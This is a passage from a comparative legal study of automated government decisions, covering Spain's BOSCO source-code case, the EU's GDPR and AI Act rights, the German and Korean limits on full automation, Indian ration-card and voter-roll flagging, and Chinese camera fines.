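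AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that studies automated decisions, reported in *Spain* that about 1.5 million households had been approved for the discount by the deadline, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million that met the criteria. Some people never applied, but more than half a million applications were rejected. The discount was worth €137 a year to a person earning less than €470 a month.

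Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, had built an online tool with the competition regulator to help people apply. Rejected applicants began to contact Civio. In one example, a widowed pensioner applied on the ground of low income. Her income was over the limit, and BOSCO rejected her automatically, even though she could still qualify because of her status. The program seemed to test only the ground on which she had applied.

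Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical documents and source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council, which rules on requests for public information, ordered the ministry to release the technical specification, the test results and other documents explaining how the program worked, but not the code. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), these documents showed that the software was rejecting eligible applicants. Disclosure therefore helped expose errors even without the code. Civio worked with the authorities to reduce the problem, but nobody has established how many of the half-million rejections were wrong.

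### Six years of refusals

Civio went to court in June 2019. A central administrative court rejected its claim in December 2021, and the National Court rejected its appeal in April 2024, according to *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) that ended the case.

Civio had argued that copyright does not protect work done inside a public administration. The National Court disagreed, because Spanish law expressly recognises the intellectual property rights that authorities hold in their own software.

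The security objection was more detailed. A senior IT official at the industry ministry, which ran BOSCO's systems, warned that an attacker could study the code and find an unknown flaw. The attacker might then reach other databases as well as data on applicants' incomes, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence, and the ministry would struggle to detect the intrusion. The lower courts accepted this, and the National Court noted that Civio had offered no technical evidence in reply.

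The National Court also accepted the government lawyer's argument that BOSCO was only a tool within a procedure that ended in an ordinary administrative decision, which a court could review under the ordinary rules. On this view, whether a refusal was lawful depended on the conditions in the regulations, not on the software. The Italian judges had started from the opposite view. The Spanish court's reasoning is largely right for a determined applicant. The widowed pensioner could have compared the regulations with her own papers and argued that she qualified. But it does nothing for people who accept a refusal without checking it, and it leaves the rule inside the program outside any review.

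### The Supreme Court's answer

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. The transparency council, whose 2019 decision had started the litigation, had by then stopped opposing the appeal. Civio had offered a narrower alternative, access only to the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the parameters with those in the law. The court ordered the release of the source code itself.

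The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for open code and welcomed the result, summarises the court's reasoning in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026). The court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against an authority. The authority must justify any exception in proportion to the interests at stake. The public interest was strong here because Civio wanted to check whether a program that decides on a social right was treating vulnerable people lawfully.

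On intellectual property, the court held that a mere risk of harm to the administration's rights did not outweigh the interest in disclosure. It does not seem to have accepted Civio's claim that the State had no copyright. Because the State owned BOSCO, the ruling leaves open the harder case of a private supplier that sells the same program to many customers and would have more to lose.

On security, the court pointed out that the code contains no personal data about applicants. It accepted that publication could increase some risks, but thought it would also push the administration to design the software carefully and let outsiders find weaknesses that officials had missed. This is a reasonable answer to a general fear of hackers. It would be less convincing if an expert had identified a specific flaw that the ministry could not fix in time. A court could then sensibly delay publication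 until the flaw was fixed.

Civio had still not received the code at the end of 2025, and its annual report made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio's page of case documents, recorded no delivery as of August 2026. Such delays are common in Spain. Civio has counted 324 transparency rulings that central government ignored between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level.

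Even full compliance would not give anyone the discount, because the lawsuit was about access to information and the courts did not examine any refusal of the discount. But like the SyRI claimants, Civio did not need to be a victim, because anyone may ask for public information.

### What EU law lets a person ask for

The GDPR gives rights to the person whose data an authority uses, so an organisation like Civio cannot rely on it in the same way. Under Article 15, a person may ask whether an automated decision has been made about them. If so, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

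On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer could not be relied on to pay. The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might help to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

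That kind of explanation would have been useful in Spain. If BOSCO had shown the widowed pensioner that she would have received the discount with a lower income, she or an adviser could have seen that the program was applying an income limit that did not apply to her. Article 15 would probably cover her case because, much as with the phone customer, a company acted on someone else's automated answer.

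The court also ruled that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved. This is more cautious than the Italian position, under which suppliers to public authorities must accept transparency, but it prevents a company from judging its own claim to secrecy.

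Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. Under the first two exceptions, people have the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. Government decisions usually have to rely on the third, which requires the authorising law to provide suitable safeguards but does not list them. A person refused a benefit may therefore have a weaker guarantee of human intervention than a person refused a loan. In Italy, the principle of non-exclusivity helps fill this gap.

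Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an authority or company bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if an official makes the final decision.

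Article 86 takes effect on 2 August 2026. But in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main rules on this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, including the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. An authority could therefore argue that Article 86 has little to apply to before then. The Act also does not cover programs that only carry out fixed rules written by people, so BOSCO and the Italian teachers' program, as the courts described them, would probably fall outside it.

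### When the code helps and when a plain account is better

A short statement of the facts and the rule works well for eligibility decisions like BOSCO's, which depend on one household's circumstances. Most people can check such a statement against their own papers.

Allocation is different because a teacher's post depends on the preferences and points of everyone else in the ranking and on the order in which the program handles them. Teachers therefore cannot work out the correct result from the law and their own file. Telling them "you did not have enough points" explains little, since that would be true of nearly everyone who missed a first choice. To contest the result, a teacher needs the full sequence of steps and some view of how the program treated competitors. The code may be the only reliable record of that sequence.

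Access to the code also matters because programmers make mistakes, and a program may not do what its specification says. Suppose the specification correctly says that a household qualifies if its income is below a limit or if it consists of pensioners on a low pension, but the code tests only income. Each pensioner who complains can win by pointing to the specification. Someone who reads the code can find the error before anyone complains, so that it can also be corrected for people who never would. Finding such errors takes specialists, which is a good reason to give the code to organisations and court experts as well as to the people affected.

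For programs that learn from examples, the code reveals much less, because the decisive patterns are in the trained model and the data.

Governments can also disclose code without publishing it. AlgorithmWatch describes two German requests that ended in compromises. In one, the requester received the code of a voting-advice website but could not share it. In the other, the requester had to read the code of an auditing tool on a screen at the ministry. These arrangements protect copyright, but they make it hard to test a program properly, and a person who may not share the code cannot easily get a second opinion.

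Independent testing would avoid much of the dispute. An outside body could submit invented applications to the live program, including one from a widowed pensioner whose income is above the limit, and publish the program's decisions next to the ones the regulations require. The body would not need the source code or anyone's personal data. It could also repeat the test after every update, whereas a copy of the code shows only the version the ministry handed over.

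## Germany and South Korea: full automation only where officials have no choice

Italy's highest administrative court saw no reason in principle to exclude software from discretionary decisions, provided that people could find out how it worked. German and South Korean statutes, by contrast, allow a program to issue a decision on its own only if the law authorises this and leaves the authority no choice about the outcome.

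### The two statutes

Germany added section 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. An authority may issue a decision entirely automatically if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once a person meets the legal conditions, and a margin of assessment when courts defer to its judgement on whether the person meets them, as they do in a few fields such as examination marking. As Ferrari Zumbini explains, the authority must also separately consider anything a person submits that the program cannot evaluate, which in practice involves an official.

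South Korea followed in 2021 with its General Act on Public Administration. The current Korean text of Article 20, printed in the Ministry of Government Legislation's handbook for officials (법제처, *2026년도 법제업무편람*, 2026), allows an authority to issue a disposition through a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, "as provided by statute", but not where the authority has discretion. The ministry's English translation (법제처, *행정기본법*, 2021) omits the words about statute and so makes Article 20 look like a general permission, but the Korean text requires the National Assembly to authorise the automation in another law. The assembly has amended the General Act three times since 2021 without changing Article 20.

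Both limits are set by ordinary legislation, so each country's parliament can loosen them. The German interior ministry's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (October 2025), proposed amending the Administrative Procedure Act and was meant to save public authorities about €9 million a year.

Section 35a also doesn't cover German tax and social security offices, which follow their own procedural codes. Those codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and they do not expressly rule it out for discretionary decisions. Under the tax code, taxpayers can have an official handle their case, or the relevant part of it, by filling in a designated free-text field in the return. Child benefit mostly falls under the tax code, and Schmidt (2026), a member of the Bundestag, listed automating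 the first child benefit cases from the middle of the year among the measures the government had agreed.

The Spanish region of Aragon adopted a ban like Germany's in 2021, and some Kuwaiti scholars argue for a similar rule. Australia's parliament, by contrast, voted in 2026 to let programs make discretionary decisions about disability support.

### A child allowance and a hardship waiver

Suppose that a law grants €200 a month for each child under 18 who lives with the applicant. A mother has two children, aged 16 and 9. Someone enters the wrong birth year for the older one, so the program treats that child as an adult and pays for only one. After ten months the sums are:

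- Allowance due: 2 × €200 × 10 = €4,000
- Allowance paid: 1 × €200 × 10 = €2,000
- Still owed: €2,000

This is a bound decision, and a legislature could let a program make it under either statute. It is also easy to challenge. The mother needs a birth certificate and proof of address, and the judge can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to find out why the program failed. The disputes over source code in Italy and Spain matter less when the claimant can work out the right answer without the program.

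Suppose that under the same law the authority "may" waive repayment of an overpaid allowance in cases of hardship. A father owes €3,000, has lost his job and looks after a sick parent. One official might cancel the whole debt, another half of it, and a third might let him pay €50 a month for five years. All three decisions could be lawful, so neither section 35a nor Article 20 lets a program choose between them.

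The father's lawsuit is also harder because a judge who thinks he deserved more generous treatment cannot simply grant it. Under South Korea's *Administrative Litigation Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, English text, 2026), a court may cancel a discretionary decision only if the authority exceeded or abused its discretion. If a tax office demands 5 million won and the law sets the tax at 3 million, a Korean court can cancel the extra 2 million. But if a discretionary penalty is too high, the court normally cancels all of it and lets the authority set a new amount.

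### What a Korean can do about an automated decision

A Korean can challenge a wrong automated decision by the same routes as a decision made by an official. According to Moon's *Enforcement of the Framework Act on Administration*, only certain individual laws used to allow an objection to the authority, and the General Act made it available for most decisions.

| Route | Deadline | Who decides | Possible result |
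|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | 30 days | The same authority, within 14 days, or 24 if it extends the time | It corrects its decision |
| Administrative appeal | 90 days | An appeals commission within the executive | It cancels or changes an unlawful or improper decision, or orders the authority to grant an application |
| Revocation lawsuit | 90 days after learning of the decision, and normally no more than a year after it | An administrative court | It cancels an unlawful decision |
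| Re-examination | 60 days after learning of new grounds, and no more than five years after the decision | The same authority | It cancels or changes a decision that is otherwise too late to challenge |

The person can usually skip the first two steps and go straight to court. Someone who objects first has 90 days after the authority answers to appeal or sue, and since September 2025 the answer has had to explain those routes. If the authority does not answer, the 90 days start when its deadline for answering passes. The authority therefore cannot block a lawsuit by staying silent, whereas in Robodebt the lack of a formal decision blocked appeals. However, a person who keeps waiting for a reply may miss the deadline to appeal or sue.

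In the mother's case the administrative appeal may be the better route, because the appeals commission can order the payment itself. Korean law has no lawsuit in which a court orders an authority to grant a benefit. The court can cancel the refusal, and the authority must then decide again in line with the judgment. If the authority delays, the court can put pressure on it.

Korean courts may also investigate evidence on their own initiative and rely on facts that neither side raised, which helps a claimant who cannot see the program. But suing does not suspend the decision, so an authority can keep collecting a disputed debt unless the court finds an urgent need to prevent irreparable damage.

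Re-examination is useful when an error is discovered late, for instance when an audit finds a software fault two years after the refusal. It does not apply to penalties or after a final court judgment, and if the authority upholds its decision, the person cannot appeal. Administrative fines, such as those from speed cameras, cannot be challenged through objection or re-examination under the General Act. Under a separate law, these cases go to an ordinary court if the person objects within 60 days.

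All of this depends on there being a decision to challenge, and under the government's plans there may not always be one. The 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an action plan from the presidential AI strategy committee, aims to use AI to deliver welfare without requiring people to apply, and names the Child Allowance Act among the laws to amend. This would help parents who do not know about a benefit, but a family that the system overlooked would have no refusal to challenge. The Administrative Litigation Act lets people sue over an authority's failure to act, but defines that failure as not responding to an application. Parents would therefore need to keep the right to apply, even if most no longer had to.

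### The data-protection right that leaves out official decisions

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a completely automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and ask for an explanation. According to the English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, however, the article excludes "an automatic disposition by an administrative authority" under Article 20. Because the exclusion is part of the definition of an automated decision, it removes both rights.

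Denying the right to refuse makes some sense. If the law fixes the outcome, an official who takes over the case has to reach the same result unless the data are wrong, and an objection is enough to deal with that. Denying the explanation is harder to justify, since a person turned down by a company's software can get one under the same Article. The duty to give reasons in Korean administrative law partly fills the gap. Simple, repetitive decisions whose reasons are obvious to the person are exempt, which could cover many automated ones, but even then the authority must give its reasons on request.

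The exclusion probably does not protect an authority that violates Article 20. If a program makes a discretionary decision, or any decision without statutory authority, the result is not a disposition "under Article 20", and the person could argue that Article 37-2 applies.

The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, treats AI used for official decisions on eligibility for public services as "high-impact". It requires risk management, human oversight and, as far as technically feasible, an explanation of the main criteria behind a result. But these duties fall mainly on businesses that develop or supply AI, and a program that only applies fixed rules is unlikely to count as AI. The Act also creates no new appeal against an official decision.

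Another law now encourages officials to use AI in the decisions that Article 20 keeps from full automation. This expanded act on AI and data-based administration took effect on 28 August 2026 and gives public bodies a legal basis for using AI in policy and decision-making. According to 김 (2026), in the Herald Business report *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?*, the act's procedures for explanation, objection and human review are inadequate. 박 (2026) reported in *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야* that administrative lawyers meeting a few days later called for public AI to be explainable and open to objection.

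On 3 September, twelve members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed a bill that would let people demand an explanation or a fresh review of an AI judgement. The bill is meant to supplement the AI Basic Act, which concentrates on industry, technology and safety, according to *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026). New ethics standards for the public sector, described in *AI가 결정했으니 끝?* (이데일리, 2026), leave final responsibility with people when AI helps to select welfare recipients or decide on permits, and call for human oversight and redress for errors. The bill, if passed, would do more than these standards, which guide officials but do not in themselves give a refused applicant grounds for a lawsuit.

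### Discretion moves to the designers

Ferrari Zumbini argues that the division between bound and discretionary decisions no longer describes how authorities work, because automation moves discretion to the design stage, as with the hospital waiting list. In another of her examples, a municipality asks a company for software to plan bus routes. Someone has to decide whether short journeys, low costs or wide coverage matters most, and moving a stop by 900 metres may improve the network while making life harder for some residents. If the municipality accepts the single plan the software produces, it sets those priorities without public debate.

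Legislators can do the same openly by turning a discretionary benefit into a bound one, even if their aim is to allow automation. A law that replaces a nurse's judgement with fixed tiers of care hours, as in Arkansas, leaves no discretion. A program could then apply it without breaching the German or Korean limit, which only bars software from exercising discretion.

A bound decision may also require judgement about the facts. Whether two people live together has one right answer, but an official may have to weigh neighbours' statements, water bills and the couple's own account to find it. German authorities must consider what the person submits, which gives some protection, but only to people who know they should submit something.

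Ferrari Zumbini therefore proposes a second classification, into decisions that are entirely human, entirely automated or hybrid, each with its own safeguards. Fully automated decisions would need the strictest testing beforehand, easy ways to contest them and regular reviews of the results. In hybrid decisions, where an official decides after a program makes a proposal, the authority would have to make clear which parts were done by the program and which by the official.

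The hybrid category is the most useful part of the proposal. Both statutes restrict only full automation, so an authority can avoid the restrictions by having an official approve each result, and the Korean act of August 2026 will probably produce many decisions of this kind. But one of the suggested rules could strengthen the tendency to defer to the computer. An official who departs from the program's result would have to explain why, while one who agrees could cite the program's criteria, which would be less work.

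### Why the line is worth keeping

None of these objections justifies giving up the limit. Ferrari Zumbini herself calls it wise because it prevents software from making value judgements, and she intends the new classes to overlap with the old division rather than replace it.

The rule's main advantage for a claimant is that a breach is simple to prove. If the law says that an authority "may" do something and no official considered the case, the decision is unlawful, and a court can establish both points without examining the program. To show that a hybrid decision was really automated, the claimant would need to know how long the official spent on the file and how often officials overruled the software, which is information that the authority holds. In a country that had only the graded system, every claimant would need this information.

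Requiring statutory authority also helps, because a legislature has to debate the automation before it begins. Under a rule like South Korea's, a department could not lawfully introduce a fully automated scheme as an internal administrative change.

Ferrari Zumbini points out that this limit rules out many uses in social policy and resource allocation, and people may wait months for an official to approve what a program could have approved at once. A legislature could reduce these drawbacks by letting programs grant discretionary benefits in full but not refuse or reduce them. The father with the €3,000 debt could then receive a complete waiver in seconds, but an official would have to make any less favourable decision.

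## India: cancelled ration cards and flagged voters

The German and South Korean limits apply only to decisions made without an official, so they would not have prevented India's two largest disputes over software, in which officials formally made the decisions. The first was about subsidised food in the southern state of Telangana, and the second was about the right to vote, chiefly in West Bengal.

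India is a common-law country, but its higher courts have more power than English ones. They can strike down Acts of Parliament, and they accept public-interest litigation, in which a person or group sues on behalf of others whose rights are at stake. The petitioner need not be a victim, as with the associations that challenged SyRI. Article 142 of the constitution also lets the Supreme Court make any order it considers necessary for "complete justice".

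### How Samagra Vedika confused people

Telangana gives ration cards to families who earn less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in towns. They must not own a car or a business such as a shop, and no family member may have a regular job.

Officials used to check these conditions by visiting homes and reading documents. In 2016 the state added Samagra Vedika, a program from Posidex Technologies that the Hyderabad police first used to profile people of interest. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a journalistic investigation, reports that the program searches as many as 30 government databases and combines the results into a profile of each person. If the program matches someone closely enough to a record that shows a broken condition, it marks the household as ineligible.

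The errors come from how the program matches records. The vehicle register and the ration file may spell the same man's name differently, so the program uses machine learning to judge whether two records belong to the same person. Strict matching misses real car owners, while loose matching assigns a stranger's car to a poor family. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigators that a government has to justify the cost of such a system by finding enough ineligible claimants, which gives it a reason to tolerate wrong matches.

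Officials had to give reasons and evidence to reject the program's answer, but not to accept it. The same imbalance weakens Ferrari Zumbini's proposal for hybrid decisions.

The head of the state's IT department defended the system by saying that the old checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. The government also said that the system assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors. Outsiders could not test this because the department refused to release the source code, saying that the company had rights over it. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder to investigate. A reporter who investigated Indian welfare algorithms wrote on 1619 Education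 that officials never handed over files, even after an appeal authority had told them to release them.

### The rickshaw puller's car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, shares three rooms with 12 relatives and peels garlic for a living. With a ration card, her household could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 rupees in the market. Officials cancelled the card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and refused it in 2021 because her husband owned a car.

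Bee's husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw and was seriously ill with cancer. The program had matched him with another man, Syed Hyder Ali, who did own a car. ASEEM, a local non-profit, obtained the car's registration number and traced the real owner. When Bee presented this evidence, officials admitted the mistake but then said her family earned too much, which the investigators found to be untrue. In January 2024, more than seven years after the cancellation, she still had no ration card.

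Bee had to prove that she did not own a car, which is very hard to do with one's own papers. She succeeded only because a charity found information already in a government register. An official could have settled the question in minutes by visiting her home, but none came.

### The Supreme Court orders field checks

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards without notice and rejected 142,086 new applications. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* (a lakh is 100,000) attributes the cancellations to a computer algorithm and reports that the process considered 17 parameters. However, the state began using the program only in 2016, so it cannot account for all of these decisions.

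SQ Masood, an activist with ASEEM, brought a public-interest case over the cancelled ration cards in the Telangana High Court during the COVID pandemic. The court dismissed it in March 2021 because the state had lifted its lockdown, which had little to do with whether the cancellations were lawful. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India called that ruling "cryptic". On 27 April 2022 it ordered the state to check in the field all the cards it had cancelled under central government instructions of 2016. The state also had to consider cardholders' complaints promptly and explain on oath what checks it had made before cancelling. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges told the state's lawyers at the hearing that the state could not cancel cards before verifying them.

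The order did not restore any cards while the checks went on, and it did not mention the software. The latest public figures, from July 2022, are:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cards the court told the state to check | about 1,900,000 |
| Applications for a check | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

The approvals amount to 7.5 per cent of the processed cases. The error rate among all cancelled cards could be lower or higher, although the Pulitzer Center treats this figure as a minimum. The court had ordered checks on every card, but the figures cover only households that applied, about a quarter of the total. The rate could be lower because families who had moved, died or become better off had no reason to apply. It could be higher because a refusal does not show that the original cancellation was right. Officials refused Bee a second time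 after admitting that the car was not hers. At the 7.5 per cent approval rate, all the applications together would have produced about 37,000 approvals.

Some women then went to the High Court themselves. One was Maher Bee, whose family had applied for a card in 2018 and was refused in 2021 because of another non-existent car. Her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. In November 2023 the court found her eligible, but she had to wait until the state next issued cards. The Reporters’ Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* counts two successful petitioners, both still waiting for their cards. When Telangana invited new applications in January 2024, it used Samagra Vedika to vet them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Karen Rebelo's *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (2025) describes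 other exclusions, including in the state of Haryana, where a family database marked living people as dead.

### How millions of voters became "logical discrepancies"

The Election Commission of India began a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls in June 2025, starting in Bihar. Anand's *Yes SIR, no voters* reports that it had removed 4.7 million voters there by September. The revision then moved on to 12 other states and territories. Voters had to register again and show that they or a relative appeared on a roll from about 20 years earlier. Those who could not had to produce documents.

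For the second phase the Commission introduced software to find these links, which was meant to spare most people the paperwork. The Reporters’ Collective's *ECI’s software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects* (a crore is 10 million) explains what happened next. The software also checked whether each link looked plausible, and flagged a "logical discrepancy" if, for example:

- more than six voters claimed the same ancestor
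- a parent was less than 15 years older than the voter
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older
- the relative's name differed from the name on the old roll.

West Bengal's old rolls were on paper and mostly in Bengali, so the software compared scanned, machine-transliterated text with what voters had written in English. The Reporters' Collective's *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal* gives the example of the surname Xalxo, which the software rendered as "Khalkho" and then treated as a mismatch. The software could also flag people who had shortened Mohammed to Md. The state's electoral office admitted "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 rolls. Districts with many Muslim residents had especially high numbers of flags, although no rule referred to religion. Spelling habits may explain some of this, but outsiders cannot tell how much without the Commission's data.

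Prominent people were also flagged. Scroll reported that the economist Amartya Sen, a Nobel laureate, received a notice because of the age gap between him and his parents. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* describes how a former High Court judge, Sahidullah Munshi, was listed as "not found" after submitting his documents twice. Officials restored him once the case became public.

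By mid-December 2025 the software had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, about 17 per cent of voters, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh. For January, SCC Online's *West Bengal SIR* gives a West Bengal count of about 13.6 million, while News On AIR's *SC directs ECI to display names of voters under logical discrepancies* (2026) gives 12.5 million. The flagged people were still on the draft roll. They did not include the 5.8 million whom officials had already removed as dead, moved away or unregistered, or the roughly 3 million with no link to the old roll.

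The software had little basis in the published rules. The Reporters' Collective's *ECI's top WB officer sent orders to state officials on WhatsApp* notes that the early written orders did not mention it, and that flagged voters had to produce documents that the written rules for this phase did not require. Shortly before using the software, the Commission had told the Supreme Court that its software for finding duplicate voters varied in accuracy.

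### The Commission's defence

The Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not generate notices automatically, and that local registration officers signed each one "after application of mind", using information from field staff who knew the voters. If so, a flag only prompted a human decision. But two officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, each notice would get less than half a minute. A senior official said it was nearly impossible to weed out the minor errors at that volume.

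The Commission's better argument is that a flag removed nobody by itself, because the voter could attend a hearing and bring documents. Checks for implausible family links are also a reasonable way to look for false registrations. These points justify using the flags to choose which records officials should examine first, but not making more than 10 million people prove their right to vote because of errors that field staff could have corrected from their desks.

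### Judges take over the decisions

Petitioners, including the state's then chief minister, asked the Supreme Court to stop the revision or hold the 2026 state election on the old roll. The Court refused but tried to make the process fairer. On 19 January 2026, the Supreme Court of India (2026) ordered officials to display flagged voters' names in public offices and to let those voters submit documents through a representative.

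The state government and the Commission still disagreed over the rank of the officers deciding the claims. On 20 February, in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026), the Supreme Court described a "trust deficit" between the two and, with their agreement, used Article 142 to hand the undecided claims to judges. On 10 March it added an appeal to tribunals of retired senior judges. By early April the judges deciding the claims, about 700 of them working through holidays, had decided more than six million objections. Each had decided about 8,600 in about six weeks, or around 200 a day.

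The 19 tribunals opened on 13 April, ten days before polling began, and by then people had filed more than 3.4 million appeals. That day the Supreme Court ruled that a voter who won an appeal before polling could vote, but one whose appeal was still pending could not. The Court reasoned that if a pending appeal were enough to let someone vote, people who had objected to a registered voter could demand that this voter be kept from voting. It also said that, after checks by judges, the old entries could no longer be presumed correct.

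The concern about objectors is fair, but the Court could have treated the two groups differently. Its solution put the whole burden of delay on people who had been on the roll before the revision. One was the petitioner in *Muddassir Ahmed Siddique Vs. The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026), who appealed on 9 April and was still waiting on 27 April, two days before the last polling day.

### The appeals after the election

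By 7 August the tribunals had put 75,443 people on the roll and excluded 7,339, and another 3,727,838 appeals were pending, according to official figures in Chatterjee's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far*. The Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals* reports that a lawyer for the petitioners said at a November hearing that about 93 per cent of decided appeals against deletion had succeeded.

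The tribunals may have heard the strongest cases first, so the remaining appeals might succeed less often. Even so, such a high rate suggests that many of the first judges' decisions were wrong, which is not surprising at 200 cases a day. If only half of the removed voters who appealed were eligible, more than a million people wrongly missed the state election.

For months, the Court did not know how many appeals came from removed voters. In August, lawyers told it that 80 per cent of the appeals challenged people's inclusion (Jain, *80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion*, 2026). In September, the Commission gave the number pending without a breakdown (Jain, *37 Lakh Appeals Pending; Less Than 3% Disposed By Appellate Tribunals*, 2026). The Court received a breakdown on 23 November, which put appeals from removed voters at 2.2 million of 3.8 million, or 58 per cent (Roy, *Supreme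 Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list*). The Court told the tribunals to hear those appeals first and ordered the Commission to arrange more tribunals. Voters in Kolkata, where municipal elections were approaching, got priority.

In September 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran estimated that clearing all the appeals would take more than 12 years at the current pace. Even if the removed voters' appeals were heard first, they would take about seven years at that pace. Jagran also reported that the Commission had asked for more tribunals and digital hearings.

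The Court had still not decided whether the flags were legal. It had upheld the Bihar revision, but that revision had not initially used logical discrepancies. In October 2026, during a case about notices to voters in Delhi, the Commission's lawyer argued that the Court had already approved every stage. Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that the Court had allowed the category in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement and had not finally ruled on it, according to Nagaland Post's *Legality of ‘logical discrepancy’ in voter rolls not decided* (2026). The election covered by that arrangement had been held six months earlier.

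### One petitioner and millions of claims

Public-interest litigation dealt well with the problems that defeated most people in Robodebt. Masood could sue without having had a ration card cancelled, the state could not end the case by restoring one family's rations, and a few petitioners obtained orders covering everyone affected. The judges could also create a new system of tribunals, which few courts elsewhere could do.

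But in both disputes the orders improved people's hearings and still left them to prove their own eligibility. Unless the court puts the burden on the authority, an order that covers 1.9 million households helps only those who hear about it, apply and persuade an official. The Supreme Court could have told Telangana to reinstate every card until a field officer had visited the household. Some ineligible families would have received cheap rice for a few more months, but that would have done much less harm than leaving families like Bee's without it for years. A similar rule would have been harder to apply to voters, because officials cannot take back a vote once it is cast. The Court could instead have barred the Commission from summoning flagged voters until an official had compared their records with the paper roll.

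In November the petitioners' lawyer warned that people removed from the voter rolls might lose their rations too. Justice Bagchi answered that the proceedings concerned only the electoral rolls, so anyone who lost both would have to make a second claim.

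## China: camera fines, health codes and the administrative courts

A private person in China can sue only over an official act that affects their own interests, whereas in India a single activist could sue on behalf of everyone whose ration card the state had cancelled. Only state prosecutors may bring public-interest cases against the Chinese authorities, and only in certain fields, such as pollution and food safety. Disputes about official software therefore reach Chinese judges one person at a time, often over a traffic fine too small to justify the time needed to contest it.

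### From the first notice to the courtroom

A person's first chance to object comes before the penalty. The Administrative Penalty Law requires an authority to tell people the facts and the legal basis and to listen to their side, and people who face a heavy penalty can ask for a formal hearing. In a model case published by China's Ministry of Justice, an enforcement platform alerted transport officials in Inner Mongolia in August 2024 that five of a company's dangerous-goods lorries had operated outside their home area for more than three months without registering. Officials took every later step. They twice ordered the company to comply, held a hearing and closed the company for 30 days. The company applied for a review in January 2025 but later withdrew the application.

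Fines of up to 200 yuan (about $28) follow a simplified procedure, which the traffic police run largely online. Yu, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes it in *交警非现场执法的规范构建* (2021). A camera records a violation, staff check the record and enter it into the system, and the police notify the car's owner. The owner can then object through an app or a self-service platform, and an objection sends the case to an officer. If the owner confirms the violation instead, the platform issues the penalty decision under an electronic seal and takes the payment.

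A case before the Putuo District People's Government (2025) in Shanghai shows how quickly a camera fine can be processed. On 24 February a camera recorded a car from another province in a tunnel closed to such cars at that hour. The police texted the driver on 27 February, allowing 30 days to respond, and the driver settled the matter online the next day. The driver then asked the district government to cancel the fine, blaming a traffic jam.

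That request was an application for administrative reconsideration, China's form of appeal within the executive branch. Legislators overhauled the reconsideration law, effective 1 January 2024, to make this the main channel for disputes with officials (黄, 2024). Local governments now hear most of these cases. Previously, a person could also apply to the department above the one that had made the decision.

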